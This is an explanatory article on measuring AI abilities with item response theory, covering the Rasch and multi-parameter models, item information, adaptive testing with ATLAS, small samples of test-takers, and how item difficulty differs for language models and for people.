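# Measuring AI abilities as matters of degree: item response models, difficulty and ability thresholds

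## Scores, success rates and abilities

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental traits, such as skill in reading or arithmetic, from people's answers to test questions. Psychometricians treat an ability as a matter of degree. A test-taker with more of it can pass harder questions. They can't observe the ability directly, so they estimate it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Since the mid-2010s, some AI researchers have applied the same methods to AI systems, which most people still compare by their average scores on standard tests.

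Such a test is usually a benchmark, a fixed collection of items. An item is a single question or task: a word problem, a pair of sentences to classify, a bug to repair in a program. The test-taker is a system, meaning an AI model together with the prompt and tools that the testers give it. A scoring rule turns each answer into a number, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the average of those numbers is the system's success rate over the items. Many systems answer differently from one attempt to the next, so testers can also measure a success rate over repeated attempts at one item, which is a different quantity. Mistakes can occur in scoring. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a popular set of mathematical word problems, are faulty; on one of them the grading accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

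### Why an average belongs to a system and a set of items

Even with perfect scoring, an average describes two things at once. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes it as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)],

where the sum runs over the items μ in the set M. Here π is the system, R(π, μ) is its result on an item, E[R(π, μ)] is the result to expect on average if the result varies, and p(μ) is the weight of the item, which on most benchmarks is the same for all. The system is only one of the three arguments of Φ. The other two belong to whoever built the test.

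Suppose a system passes 95% of easy items and 30% of hard ones. On a benchmark with 80 easy items and 20 hard ones, its expected success rate is 82%. With the proportions swapped, the same system's expected success rate is 43%. The same results could also be reported as a worst case (the lowest expected result on any item) or a best case instead of an average. Hernández-Orallo remarks that research teams often pick the problems on which they test their own methods, which can push a supposed average towards the best case.

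If one system scores 80% on a test and another scores 50%, the first is probably better at whatever the items require. But Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that both may be poor if the items were trivial, and that two systems that each score 99% may differ a great deal on harder items that the test lacks. People evaluate a system mostly to predict how it will do on tasks outside the test. Hernández-Orallo (2021), in the workshop slides *Metrics and Measurement Methods*, says that an average carries over to a new item if that item comes from the same distribution as the old ones and the conditions of use stay the same, but that this is almost never the case.

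### Performance, ability and the graded question

Performance is how well a system did on a particular set of items, so it depends on which items are used. Evaluators use performance to infer ability, a property of the system that is meant to stay the same when the items change. Psychometricians call any such quantity a latent trait because it cannot be observed directly, only estimated from a pattern of responses.

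Burden, who uses the word "capability" for ability, illustrates the difference between performance and ability with mazes. An evaluator measuring performance reports the percentage of test mazes the system solved, while one measuring ability might report the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to the test raises the percentage but should not change the largest size the system can reliably solve. Finding that size takes more work, because the evaluator has to know what makes a maze hard and how difficulty affects success.

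Unlike reporting a percentage, naming an ability also assumes that there is a single thing to measure, which may be false. Burden compares abilities to gravity, another unobserved quantity that scientists posit because it explains what they observe, and argues that positing an ability is justified largely by how well it predicts future results. Many benchmarks are published without a definition of what they measure. Truong and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which the share was about 22%.

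Public debates about AI tend to focus on yes-or-no questions, such as whether it can reason, plan or understand. If abilities come in degrees, it is better to ask up to what difficulty a system succeeds, and how often. Suppose a system solves nearly every maze up to 10 squares on a side, half of those with 20, and almost none with 40. We can't say whether it can solve mazes until we specify a size and a success rate. Suppose also that the system gets stuck on every attempt at one particular maze only 5 squares wide.

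This system is easier to describe than the description is to interpret. If an evaluator gives it a maze ability of 20, what does the number mean, and does it mean the same for another system? If it solves half of the 20-square mazes, does that show the ability those mazes require, a lesser degree of it, or luck? Should a system count as "able to solve" mazes at a success rate of 50%, 80% or 99%? How much does the small maze that it always fails count against the thousands that it solves? How many such mazes could go unnoticed in an average of 70%? Psychometricians faced versions of most of these questions earlier, when testing people.

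### From true scores to latent traits

The older body of theory, classical test theory, grew out of papers that the English psychologist Charles Spearman published from 1904. Its basic equation is

X = T + E:

the observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E. The true score is the average that a test-taker would get over endlessly many independent sittings of the same test. The error covers whatever varies between sittings, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep.

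Much of the theory concerns reliability, the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from variation in true scores. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, give a formula from 1923 by the American statistician Truman Kelley, which uses the reliability r to estimate a true score:

estimated T = r · X + (1 − r) · (population mean).

With a reliability of 0.8 and a population mean of 60, someone who scores 90 has an estimated true score of 84. The less reliable the test, the closer the estimate moves to the mean.

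None of this corrects for the choice of items. A true score is free of luck, but the same person has a lower one on a harder test. Hambleton and Jones (1993) credit the American psychometrician Frederic Lord with making explicit in 1953 that observed and true scores depend on the test, while ability scores do not. The essay *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* similarly compares conventional tests to rubber yardsticks: "Change the items and you have a new yardstick again." Spearman had less reason to worry about this because, according to Clauser and colleagues, he wanted correlations between tests as evidence about the nature of intelligence and took little interest in what any one person's score meant.

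The remedy was to put people and test items on one scale. In 1925 the psychologist Louis Thurstone placed each question at the point on the ability scale where half of the test-takers would answer it correctly. He also plotted the share of correct answers against school grade and got S-shaped curves, some steeper than others. Ledyard Tucker gave such curves a mathematical form in 1946. In 1950 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who worked mainly on attitudes, contributed the idea that an unobserved trait lies behind the responses. Lord's *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952) showed that the relation between a test score and the underlying ability is not simple and depends on how difficult the items are and how they correlate with one another. In the late 1950s Allan Birnbaum rewrote Lord's models in a form that was easier to compute.

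The result was item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties, especially its difficulty. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch independently developed the simplest of these models. He started with data from a military examination in 1952 and published the model in 1960. It lets the analyst separate the person's ability from the item's difficulty. Clauser and colleagues report that Rasch had not set out to achieve this separation and saw its importance only in 1959, when the economist Ragnar Frisch expressed astonishment at it.

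Researchers have long disagreed about how far to trust the separation of ability from item difficulty. At a debate in San Francisco in 1992, Benjamin Wright, Rasch's chief advocate in the United States, argued that measurement requires Rasch's model and that researchers should get better data when their data do not fit it. Ronald Hambleton replied that the model has to fit the data, and that Lord had already rejected the simplest model because it fitted worse than its rivals. Testing organisations have since widely adopted the simplest model, mostly because it is easy to run and needs fewer test-takers. Hambleton's point applies whichever model they use, because the mathematics guarantees that ability estimates stay the same when the items change only for data that fit the model. Whether real answers fit, from people or from machines, has to be checked each time.

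### The move into AI evaluation

In AI research, the most persistent advocate of measuring abilities was José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, who made the case in a 2014 lecture and then in a journal article, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016). He distinguishes between specialised and general systems. Engineers build a specialised system for one task, so it makes sense to test it on that task. He even suggests that such a test evaluates the researchers more than the machine, since the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue could claim to be the ones who beat Garry Kasparov. A general system will meet tasks that nobody listed in advance, so evaluators need to know what it can do or learn to do. Few researchers were concerned with this when nearly every AI product did one thing, but it is harder to ignore now that one model writes programs, proves theorems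 and answers medical questions. *Just aware enough* (2026) makes almost the same distinction and adds that information about abilities bears on how a system will behave outside narrowly controlled conditions.

*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) was, as far as its authors knew, the first application of IRT to language processing. The researchers took 180 pairs of sentences from a Stanford dataset, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All five original annotators had agreed on the label for half of the pairs, and only four had agreed for the other half, which the researchers took to be harder. They paid about 1,000 online workers to label each half, fitted item response models to the answers, and removed items that did not fit or did not separate strong workers from weak ones,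 which left 124. They then ran a neural network from 2015 on these items and placed it on the workers' scale, where 0 is the average worker and 1 is one standard deviation above.

| Items | Success rate over items | Ability estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, easier | 87.9% | 1.54 |
| Contradiction, harder | 78.9% | 1.78 |
| Neutral, easier | 88% | 0.42 |
| Neutral, harder | 83% | 0.44 |
| Implication, easier | 96.5% | −0.13 |

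On the harder items the success rate drops by nine points for contradiction and five for neutral pairs, while the ability estimates barely move for neutral pairs and rise a little for contradiction. The last row is the most instructive. The network's highest success rate goes with its lowest ability estimate, slightly below the average worker, because those items were easy for nearly everyone. (No harder implication items survived the fitting, so that row has no partner.)

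This demonstration is weaker than it looks. Lalor and colleagues computed the success rates on a larger pool of items than they used for the ability estimates. They also calibrated the easier and harder halves separately, on different workers. The network's standing among people who had answered the same items therefore stayed roughly constant, and a plain percentile rank might have stayed about as constant.

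Other researchers left people out of the comparison. In a 2016 conference paper, *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues treated each example in a dataset as an item and each of 128 classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) as a test-taker. They defined a classifier's ability as the level of difficulty at which it can solve examples. A classifier that gets every simple example right and every hard one wrong may therefore rank below one that misses a few simple examples but solves some hard ones, even though the first can easily have the higher success rate. In *Item response theory in AI*, Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2019) developed the method further and acknowledged that the analysis is relative to the population of models that take part.

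The same limit applies to the Stanford sentences, but the population there is online workers. An ability of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the average online worker, whereas on a scale built from 128 classifiers it would mean a position relative to those classifiers. IRT makes a score depend less on the items by using other test-takers' answers to estimate how hard the items are, but this makes the score depend on who those test-takers were.

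## How item response models estimate ability and difficulty

In the Rasch model, the simplest in item response theory, the probability that a system passes an item depends only on the gap between the system's ability, written θ (the Greek letter theta), and the item's difficulty, b:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

An item's difficulty is the ability at which P is 0.5, so that success is as likely as failure. The mathematics does not, however, make 50% the threshold for saying that a system "can do" an item. P approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as it falls below. Plotting P against ability (θ) gives the item's characteristic curve, which has the S shape that Thurstone found in school data.

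The formula is easier to work with when written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is θ − b, so one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any item by about 2.7.

The table gives the chance that a system with an ability of 1 succeeds on each of five items, which have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. It gives the chances first under the Rasch model and then with an allowance for guessing, explained below.

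| Difficulty b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success, no guessing | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Probability of success, guessing floor of 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

If there is no guessing, the five probabilities add up to 3.33, so the expected success rate over the items is 67%. The system will fail the item at b = 0 about once in four tries, even though that item is below its ability, and will pass the hardest item about as often, even though that item is above it.

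If the Rasch model holds for a group of test-takers, analysts can compare the difficulty of two items without knowing how able the test-takers are. Suppose a system with ability θ passes exactly one of two items, whose difficulties are b₁ and b₂. The odds that it passed the first rather than the second are exp(θ − b₁) / exp(θ − b₂). The θ cancels, leaving exp(b₂ − b₁). If the difficulties are 0 and 1, for example, the system is about 2.7 times as likely to have passed the easier item as the harder one, whatever its ability.

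### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model gives every item a curve of the same steepness. Real items vary. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The curve has a slope of a/4 at θ = b. The system with an ability of 1 has a 12% chance of success on the hardest of the five items if a = 2, and a 38% chance if a = 0.5. An item with a discrimination near zero gives every system nearly the same chance, so answers to it contain almost no information about ability.

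The extra parameter makes the cancellation fail, because θ now has a different multiplier for each item. The Rasch model gives two systems the same ability estimate if they pass the same number of items, whichever items those are, but the two-parameter model weights each pass by the item's discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theories of capability behind AI evaluations, points out that two systems with the same success rate can therefore receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discriminations.

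*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models that both passed 83.3% of the items in WinoGrande, a benchmark that tests working out what a pronoun refers to. One received an ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6. The first had done better on the harder items, which counted for more because they also discriminated better. The two-parameter model does not give an item more weight for difficulty alone.

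Guessing calls for a third parameter. On a question with four options, a system that knows nothing will still be right about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model puts a floor, c, under the curve:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With c = 0.25, the chance on the hardest of the five items rises from 0.27 to 0.45, while the easiest barely changes. At θ = b the probability is now 0.625, halfway between the floor and 1. The curve is flatter as well. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), an early transfer of these models from people to AI systems, gives the slope at that point as a(1 − c)/4, which is a quarter less than before when c = 0.25. The floor also makes the model discount surprising successes, since a weak system that passes a very hard multiple-choice item probably guessed. (Some analysts add a fourth parameter, a ceiling below 1, for items that even the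 best systems sometimes fail.)

### From a table of answers to estimates

So far we have treated abilities and difficulties as known, but in practice the analyst has only a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each system and a column for each item.

Suppose first that the difficulties of the five items are known, and a system passes four of them. Under the Rasch model, the ability that makes this result most probable is the one at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. The expected number is 3.33 at θ = 1, which is too low, and 4.00 at θ = 1.93, so the estimate is 1.93. If the system had passed only three items, the estimate would have been 0.59, more than one unit lower.

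A system that passes all five has no finite estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect record slightly more likely. This causes problems in practice when strong systems are tested on old benchmarks. Analysts usually avoid this by assuming in advance that abilities follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle, or by adding a correction term to the formula.

When the difficulties are unknown too, they must be estimated from the same table as the abilities. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) start from rough guesses, then alternate between finding the best abilities with the item parameters held fixed and finding the best item parameters with the abilities held fixed, until the estimates stop changing. Because the two-parameter formula multiplies one unknown by another, this method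 may settle on a solution that is not the best one overall. Marginal estimation instead averages over an assumed distribution of abilities while fitting the items, so the number of unknowns does not grow with each new test-taker.

The data do not determine the origin or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each gap θ − b unchanged, and so every predicted probability stays the same. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. The Rasch model fixes the discrimination at 1, which sets the unit but not the origin. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability and solve it by convention, most often by giving some reference group, such as the online workers who labelled the Stanford sentences, a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

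An ability of 2 is therefore not twice an ability of 1. A 1.2 from one analysis is comparable to a 1.2 from another only if the two share items or test-takers that tie the scales together. Li and colleagues faced this problem within a single study, which included HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Fitting the whole test at once required too much computation, so they split it into 50 parts and fitted each separately. Every system had answered every part, so they could shift and stretch the 50 scales until the systems' abilities had the same average and spread on each.

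### What the models assume

These estimates mean what they seem to mean only if three assumptions hold at least roughly, and AI systems strain each of them.

One assumption is that a single ability lies behind all the answers. This may seem doubtful for MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 14,042 questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to high school psychology. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) allowed one ability for science and mathematics subjects and another for the rest. They estimated the correlation between the two at 0.965, which is below 1 but close enough that using a single ability would lose little information for many purposes.

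Local independence is the assumption that, once we know a system's ability and the items' parameters, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. If a system's training data included one chapter of a textbook, it may pass all ten questions taken from that chapter, and those passes are then weaker evidence of ability than passes on ten unrelated questions. Fitting an item response model also requires independence between test-takers. Language models violate this requirement when developers turn one base model into dozens of variants, which inherit what it memorised and what it gets wrong. Takayama and Shimizu found signs of this in MMLU's questions on government and politics. When they plotted estimated ability against the average probability that a model gave to the right answer, the points split into several curved bands, and models derived from Mistral, a French family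 of language models, made up most of one band.

The remaining assumption is that success becomes more likely as ability rises. An item with a wrong answer key violates this assumption, because a strong system gives the true answer and is marked wrong. Paquin and Jain cite an error rate of 6.49% for MMLU's labels. The assumption also fails when an item is unrelated to the ability that the rest of the test measures. In the analysis by Takayama and Shimizu, 121 of the 270 high school mathematics items had a discrimination of exactly zero, as did 58 of the 100 college mathematics items, compared with 5 of the 193 items in government and politics. Their fitting method does not permit negative values, so success on some of the zero-discrimination items may actually become less likely as ability rises. Most of these records come from an archived leaderboard that scored models directly on the answer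 options, without letting them work through a calculation. The result is therefore out of date as evidence about mathematical ability, but it shows that an item can be hard for almost every model and still measure almost nothing.

Many analysts delete such items. Li and colleagues dropped every item whose results correlated below 0.1 with the total score, along with items that more than 95% of the systems passed. This is sensible, and testing organisations do it too. But a good fit afterwards is partly a product of the selection, so it is weak evidence that a single ability describes the original benchmark well.

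### Item information and adaptive testing

We learn more about a system from some answers than from others, and item response theory lets us calculate how much we learn from each. If a system with an ability of 1 passes the item with difficulty b = −2, we learn very little, because it had a 95% chance of passing.

Let y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The log-likelihood of one answer, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, is y·log P + (1 − y)·log(1 − P). Its slope with respect to θ measures how strongly the answer pushes the ability estimate up or down. For the two-parameter model, dP/dθ = aP(1 − P), and after cancelling, the slope is simply

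a(y − P).

On average this is zero when θ is the true ability, because passes and failures pull in opposite directions and balance out. The item's information is the variance of that pull. As y is a yes-or-no outcome with variance P(1 − P), the information is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

An item gives the most information about ability where the probability of a correct answer is 0.5, so it is most useful for measuring systems whose ability matches its difficulty. Doubling the item's discrimination quadruples its information at that ability level. If local independence holds, the information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information.

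Here are the same five items and the system with an ability of 1, with a = 1 throughout:

| Difficulty b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, no guessing | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| Information, guessing floor of 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.44 |

Guessing removes about 40% of the total information and more than half of the hardest item's, since a pass on that item may well be luck. With a standard error above 1, five items can hardly distinguish an average system from a good one. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 requires total information of 100. With no guessing and perfectly matched items, that takes 400 items with a discrimination of 1, but only about 45 with a discrimination of 3.

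Adaptive testing exploits this arithmetic. A computer gives each system the items that are most informative at its current estimated ability, instead of giving every system the same test. The method developed by Li and colleagues, called ATLAS, works like this:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0 and give the item whose difficulty is nearest to it.
2. Update the estimate from all the answers so far.
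3. Compute the information of every unused item at the new estimate, and pick one at random from the best five, so that the same few items do not come up every time.
4. Repeat until the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, with at least 30 items and at most 500.

On the five-item test, the computer would start with the item at b = 0. Assuming beforehand that abilities follow a bell curve around 0, the estimate rises to about 0.4 if the system passes, and the most informative remaining item is at b = 1. If the system fails that item, the estimate drops back and the item at b = −1 comes next.

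Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on five benchmarks, using answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the AI platform Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable language models. For HellaSwag, they estimated the parameters of 5,600 items from the answers of 3,467 models, then tested the method on 386 others. With a threshold of 0.1, the adaptive test used 41 items on average. Its estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 items by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 items drawn at random. They report that the method generally saves up to 90% of the items, which is cautious given that it saved more than 99% on HellaSwag.

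If the standard error really were 0.1 and the errors followed a bell curve, the average difference should be about 0.08, not 0.157. The difference was about twice the predicted value on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the word problems of GSM8K, but close to it on the other two benchmarks. On GSM8K, the adaptive test with 70 items was exactly as far off as 100 random items (0.150). When Li and colleagues used the estimates to reconstruct each model's ordinary success rate on GSM8K, they were off by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the random items. Adaptive testing needs far fewer items, but the standard error it reports can be too small.

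Other groups have used item response models to shorten tests in different ways. Fluid Benchmarking, by Hofmann and colleagues (2025), is also adaptive but tracks language models during training. As Li and colleagues describe it, it estimates the item parameters from 102 models and gives every system a fixed number of items. It also largely avoids faulty items, since these tend to discriminate poorly and so rarely look informative. Kipnis and colleagues (2025) gave every model the same test. They used the records of more than 5,000 language models to pick the most informative items from six benchmarks, keeping under 3% of the original 28,632. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* similarly reports that 1 to 3% of the questions in eight safety benchmarks were enough to predict how 192 language models did on the full set.

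Fixed short tests are easier to run and explain, but their ability estimates can be inaccurate. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, estimates from the main short version of HellaSwag by Kipnis and colleagues were off by 0.514, more than twice the error from 100 random items. But the Kipnis group's short versions of GSM8K, with about 240 items each, were more accurate than ATLAS.

Adaptive testing makes comparisons between systems depend entirely on the estimated item parameters. The computer keeps choosing items near each system's ability, so strong and weak systems tend to end up with similar success rates on their respective tests. Errors in the item parameters therefore lead to errors in the ability estimates, and there is no common test on which to compare raw scores instead. The algorithm is also limited to the items in the bank. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*,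 found that item difficulties on 11 popular benchmarks rarely exceeded 1, while the best systems they tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024, had abilities well above 3. Under the Rasch model, an item at b = 1 gives less than half as much information about a system at θ = 3 as an item at b = 3 would.

### Many items, few test-takers

The most serious statistical objection to using these models on AI benchmarks is that there may be too few systems to estimate the item parameters well. A school test may have 50 questions and thousands of pupils, whereas an AI benchmark may have thousands of questions and a few dozen systems. More items make the ability estimates better, but each item's parameters can be estimated only from the systems that answered it.

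The standard error of a difficulty follows from the same reasoning as that of an ability. Under the Rasch model, each system contributes at most 0.25 to the information about an item, so with N systems the standard error of b is at least 2/√N, even if every system's ability is known and exactly matches the item's difficulty. This minimum is 0.58 with 12 systems, 0.20 with 100, and 0.06 with 1,000. Discriminations and guessing floors are even harder to estimate. Takayama and Shimizu found the same square-root pattern in simulations of the two-parameter model. They also point out that asking one system the same question many times reduces the noise in its answers but does not add a test-taker.

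Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how reliably item response models can be estimated from AI benchmark data. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated answers under three item response models, so that they knew the true values. They then tried to recover those values with four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies, across 18,000 combinations of conditions. The classical methods could become too slow to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could produce unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few systems or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. The abilities of AI systems often do not follow one, because a typical sample has a cluster of strong commercial models and another of small, weak ones.

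Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters for each of 41,871 items from the answers of 12 language models, eight strong and four deliberately weak, so each item's parameters rest on at most 12 right-or-wrong answers. Their estimator, a pair of neural networks with one for the models and one for the items, correctly predicted 80% of the held-back answers, compared with 71 to 72% for conventional methods. It also ranked the 12 models identically on two halves of the test, which is good evidence for the ranking. Item parameters estimated from random subsets of the items correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with those from the full set. But the same 12 models answered every subset, so this check does not test whether the parameters would hold for different models, which is the open question.

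Public leaderboards offer thousands more systems, but many are closely related, so adding them improves difficulty estimates less than their number would imply. Paquin and Jain started with 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found only 869 distinct models and 50 combinations of base family and size. If the models in each group answered identically, the best possible standard error of a difficulty would be 0.28, as with 50 test-takers, rather than 0.06. The actual limit lies between these two values. Paquin and Jain regard the redundancy as harmless for the item parameters, and report that difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.992. But random halves contain models from the same families, so we would expect close agreement even if the difficulties reflected the quirks of a few base models. Keeping each family entirely within one half would be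 a much harder test.

One reply is to get more information from each answer. Many language models assign a probability to every option of a multiple-choice question, and a model that gives the right option 0.55 differs from one that gives it 0.99, though both would score 1. Takayama and Shimizu (November 2026) feed these probabilities into the two-parameter model alongside right-or-wrong results. In their simulations, starting from 100 systems with right-or-wrong results, adding 50 systems with probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong results. But adding a few systems with right-or-wrong results to a sample with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, because the method gives noisy and precise answers the same weight.

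The size of the gain in practice is less clear. Takayama and Shimizu chose the amount of noise in the simulated probabilities themselves, and their simulations assume that a model's probability for the right option equals its chance of being marked right. This assumption can easily fail, since a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and always picks the most probable option will be marked right every time, not 60% of the time. They also applied the method to MMLU records of 6,544 language models. For the 22 models with records in both formats, ability estimates tended to be higher from the right-or-wrong records than from the probabilities. The method is least suited to the newest systems, because a system that reasons at length before answering has no simple probability for each option, and many companies do not release such probabilities.

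*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) answers the complaint that good estimation is infeasible at scale. Fitting the two-parameter model means minimising an awkward function, which the paper replaces with a series of simple quadratics. Each quadratic equals the original function at the current estimate and lies above it everywhere else, so minimising the quadratic never makes the fit worse. On six benchmarks with 2,211 language models and up to 12,032 items, this method ran 41 to 86 times faster than the quickest alternative, while a standard package for fitting item response models failed to reach a solution on the four largest. The method does not add test-takers, so it cannot make up for having data from only 12 systems.

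Human abilities, like those of AI systems, do not always follow the bell curve that item response models often assume. Lee (2026), in *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, refitted 504 data sets from 273 studies without that assumption and found skewed, heavy-tailed and occasionally multi-peaked distributions. Reliability usually changed little when the item parameters were held fixed, but re-estimating them too made a larger difference in some data sets. This is mildly reassuring about scoring new systems on items with well-established parameters, but less so about estimating those parameters from an unusual sample.

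The shortage of test-takers affects some uses of these models more than others. A ranking of systems that have all answered thousands of items can be fairly reliable, because errors in single items tend to average out. Claims about a particular item, such as that it discriminates badly or has a difficulty of 1.3, require data from many systems that are not closely related. Adaptive tests are more vulnerable than they seem, because they pick the items with the highest estimated information, which will include some whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. The test's estimated precision is then too high and it stops too early, which may partly explain why ATLAS's estimates were off by more than its own standard error implied.

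## Difficulty, and for whom an item is difficult

An item's estimated difficulty depends on which test-takers answered it. Evaluators who call an item difficult may mean that a particular set of AI models often fails it, that people often fail it, or that people need a long time to complete it.

One multiple-choice question in ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, asks what happens to a ball rolling along the ground when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The correct answer is that it speeds up. The question is officially labelled third grade, for children of eight or nine, and an adult needs only a few seconds to answer it. But it fell in the hardest tenth when *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked ARC's 1,170 questions by how well thousands of language models had answered them. Llama3 70B and Qwen2.5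 72B, two large open models from 2024, both got it wrong.

The choice of scale affects the ability estimate. Suppose a test contains the ball question and four other items, with difficulties of −1, 0, 0 and 1, and a system passes three of the four but fails the ball question. If the ball question has a difficulty of 2, as the models' answers might suggest, the Rasch estimate of the system's ability is 0.88. If it has a difficulty of −2, as children's answers might suggest, the estimate is 0.12. The system's answers are the same in both cases, but the lower difficulty makes the test count as easier, so three passes out of five give a lower estimate. A scale based on time would also place the ball question near the bottom, because it takes only seconds.

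The time an item takes also doesn't always match how difficult it is for humans. Adding up a 300-line receipt by hand is slow, but most adults can do it. A chess puzzle that nearly everyone fails may take a grandmaster ten seconds.

### Items that models find difficult

Kordi and colleagues wanted to know whether training a model on easy examples helps it with hard ones, or the reverse. Earlier studies disagreed, and the group suspected this was partly due to human judgements of difficulty, so they ranked items by models' answers alone. They fitted a Rasch model to each of six datasets, using Open LLM Leaderboard records for between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset. They had also tried item response models with more parameters, but the four-parameter version put questions that no model had ever answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale, because its extra parameters could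 account for universal failure without high difficulty.

They then sorted each dataset by estimated difficulty and cut it into ten equal bins. They trained seven Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The gains were largest on neighbouring bins and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On distant bins, a model sometimes did worse than before training. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems, training on the hardest items lowered success on the easy ones. On GSM8K, the gains spread moderately well in the Qwen models but hardly at all in the Llama models, and on ARC, training produced almost no gains.

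If hard items only required more of the same ability than easy ones, training that raised the ability should raise success at every level of difficulty. Gains confined to nearby bins suggest that easy and hard items also differ in kind. The evidence is limited, though, because some bins were very small (about 76 items in MuSR, a set of questions about long stories), and training on so few examples may teach a model little that could transfer.

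The ranking itself held up reasonably well. Newer Qwen3 models, which were not used to fit the scale, did worse on each dataset as the bins got harder. Fitting the scale to a random quarter of the leaderboard models gave almost exactly the same ranking as fitting it to all of them, though that quarter, like Paquin and Jain's random halves, contained the same model families as the full set.

Kordi and colleagues compared their ranking with several human-centred measures, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the question or answer. Most of the correlations were below 0.3. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems. In MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, longer answers went with slightly easier questions (−0.28). One postgraduate question, about high power impulse magnetron sputtering, fell in the easiest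 bin of its dataset. The right option mentions "short, intense plasma pulses", so the technique's name is nearly enough to identify it.

None of these measures records how often people fail an item. School grade mostly reflects when pupils meet a topic, and a question can be long and easy. The MATH items also came only from the highest of that dataset's five difficulty levels, and correlations tend to be low when one measure hardly varies. So difficulty for people and difficulty for models may be more closely related than these figures suggest.

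Some items may also look hard because the marking is wrong. Kordi and colleagues checked samples from the hardest bins by hand and found five mislabelled questions in GSM8K's, under 4% of the bin. Faulty items should be more common among the hardest questions, so this is surprisingly few if Truong and colleagues are right that 8.8% of the whole benchmark is faulty, though the two groups may have counted different kinds of fault. Some of the ball question's difficulty could also come from the leaderboard, which did not let models reason before choosing an option on tests like ARC.

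### A scale built from people's answers

Unlike those proxies, the item parameters of the ENEM, Brazil's national exam for university admission, are estimated from candidates' answers. INEP, the government institute that runs the exam, publishes a difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor for every multiple-choice item. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, used these parameters to score ten language models on the 2022 and 2023 exams, which have 358 valid items in total. They did not re-estimate the difficulties from the models' answers, so the models' ability scores are on the same scale as the candidates', where 0 is roughly the average of the reference group.

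| System | Success rate over items | Ability on the human scale | Success rate in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4% | 2.74 | 84.4% |
| o4-mini | 84.4% | 1.74 | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4% | 1.27 | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 1.73 | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.1% | 1.70 | 36.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% | 0.74 | 31.8% |

All ten models did better than the average candidate, who got 39.8% of the items right. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o had nearly the same success rate, but their abilities differ by almost half a standard deviation. GPT-4o's ability is practically equal to o4-mini's, even though o4-mini's success rate was nearly ten percentage points higher.

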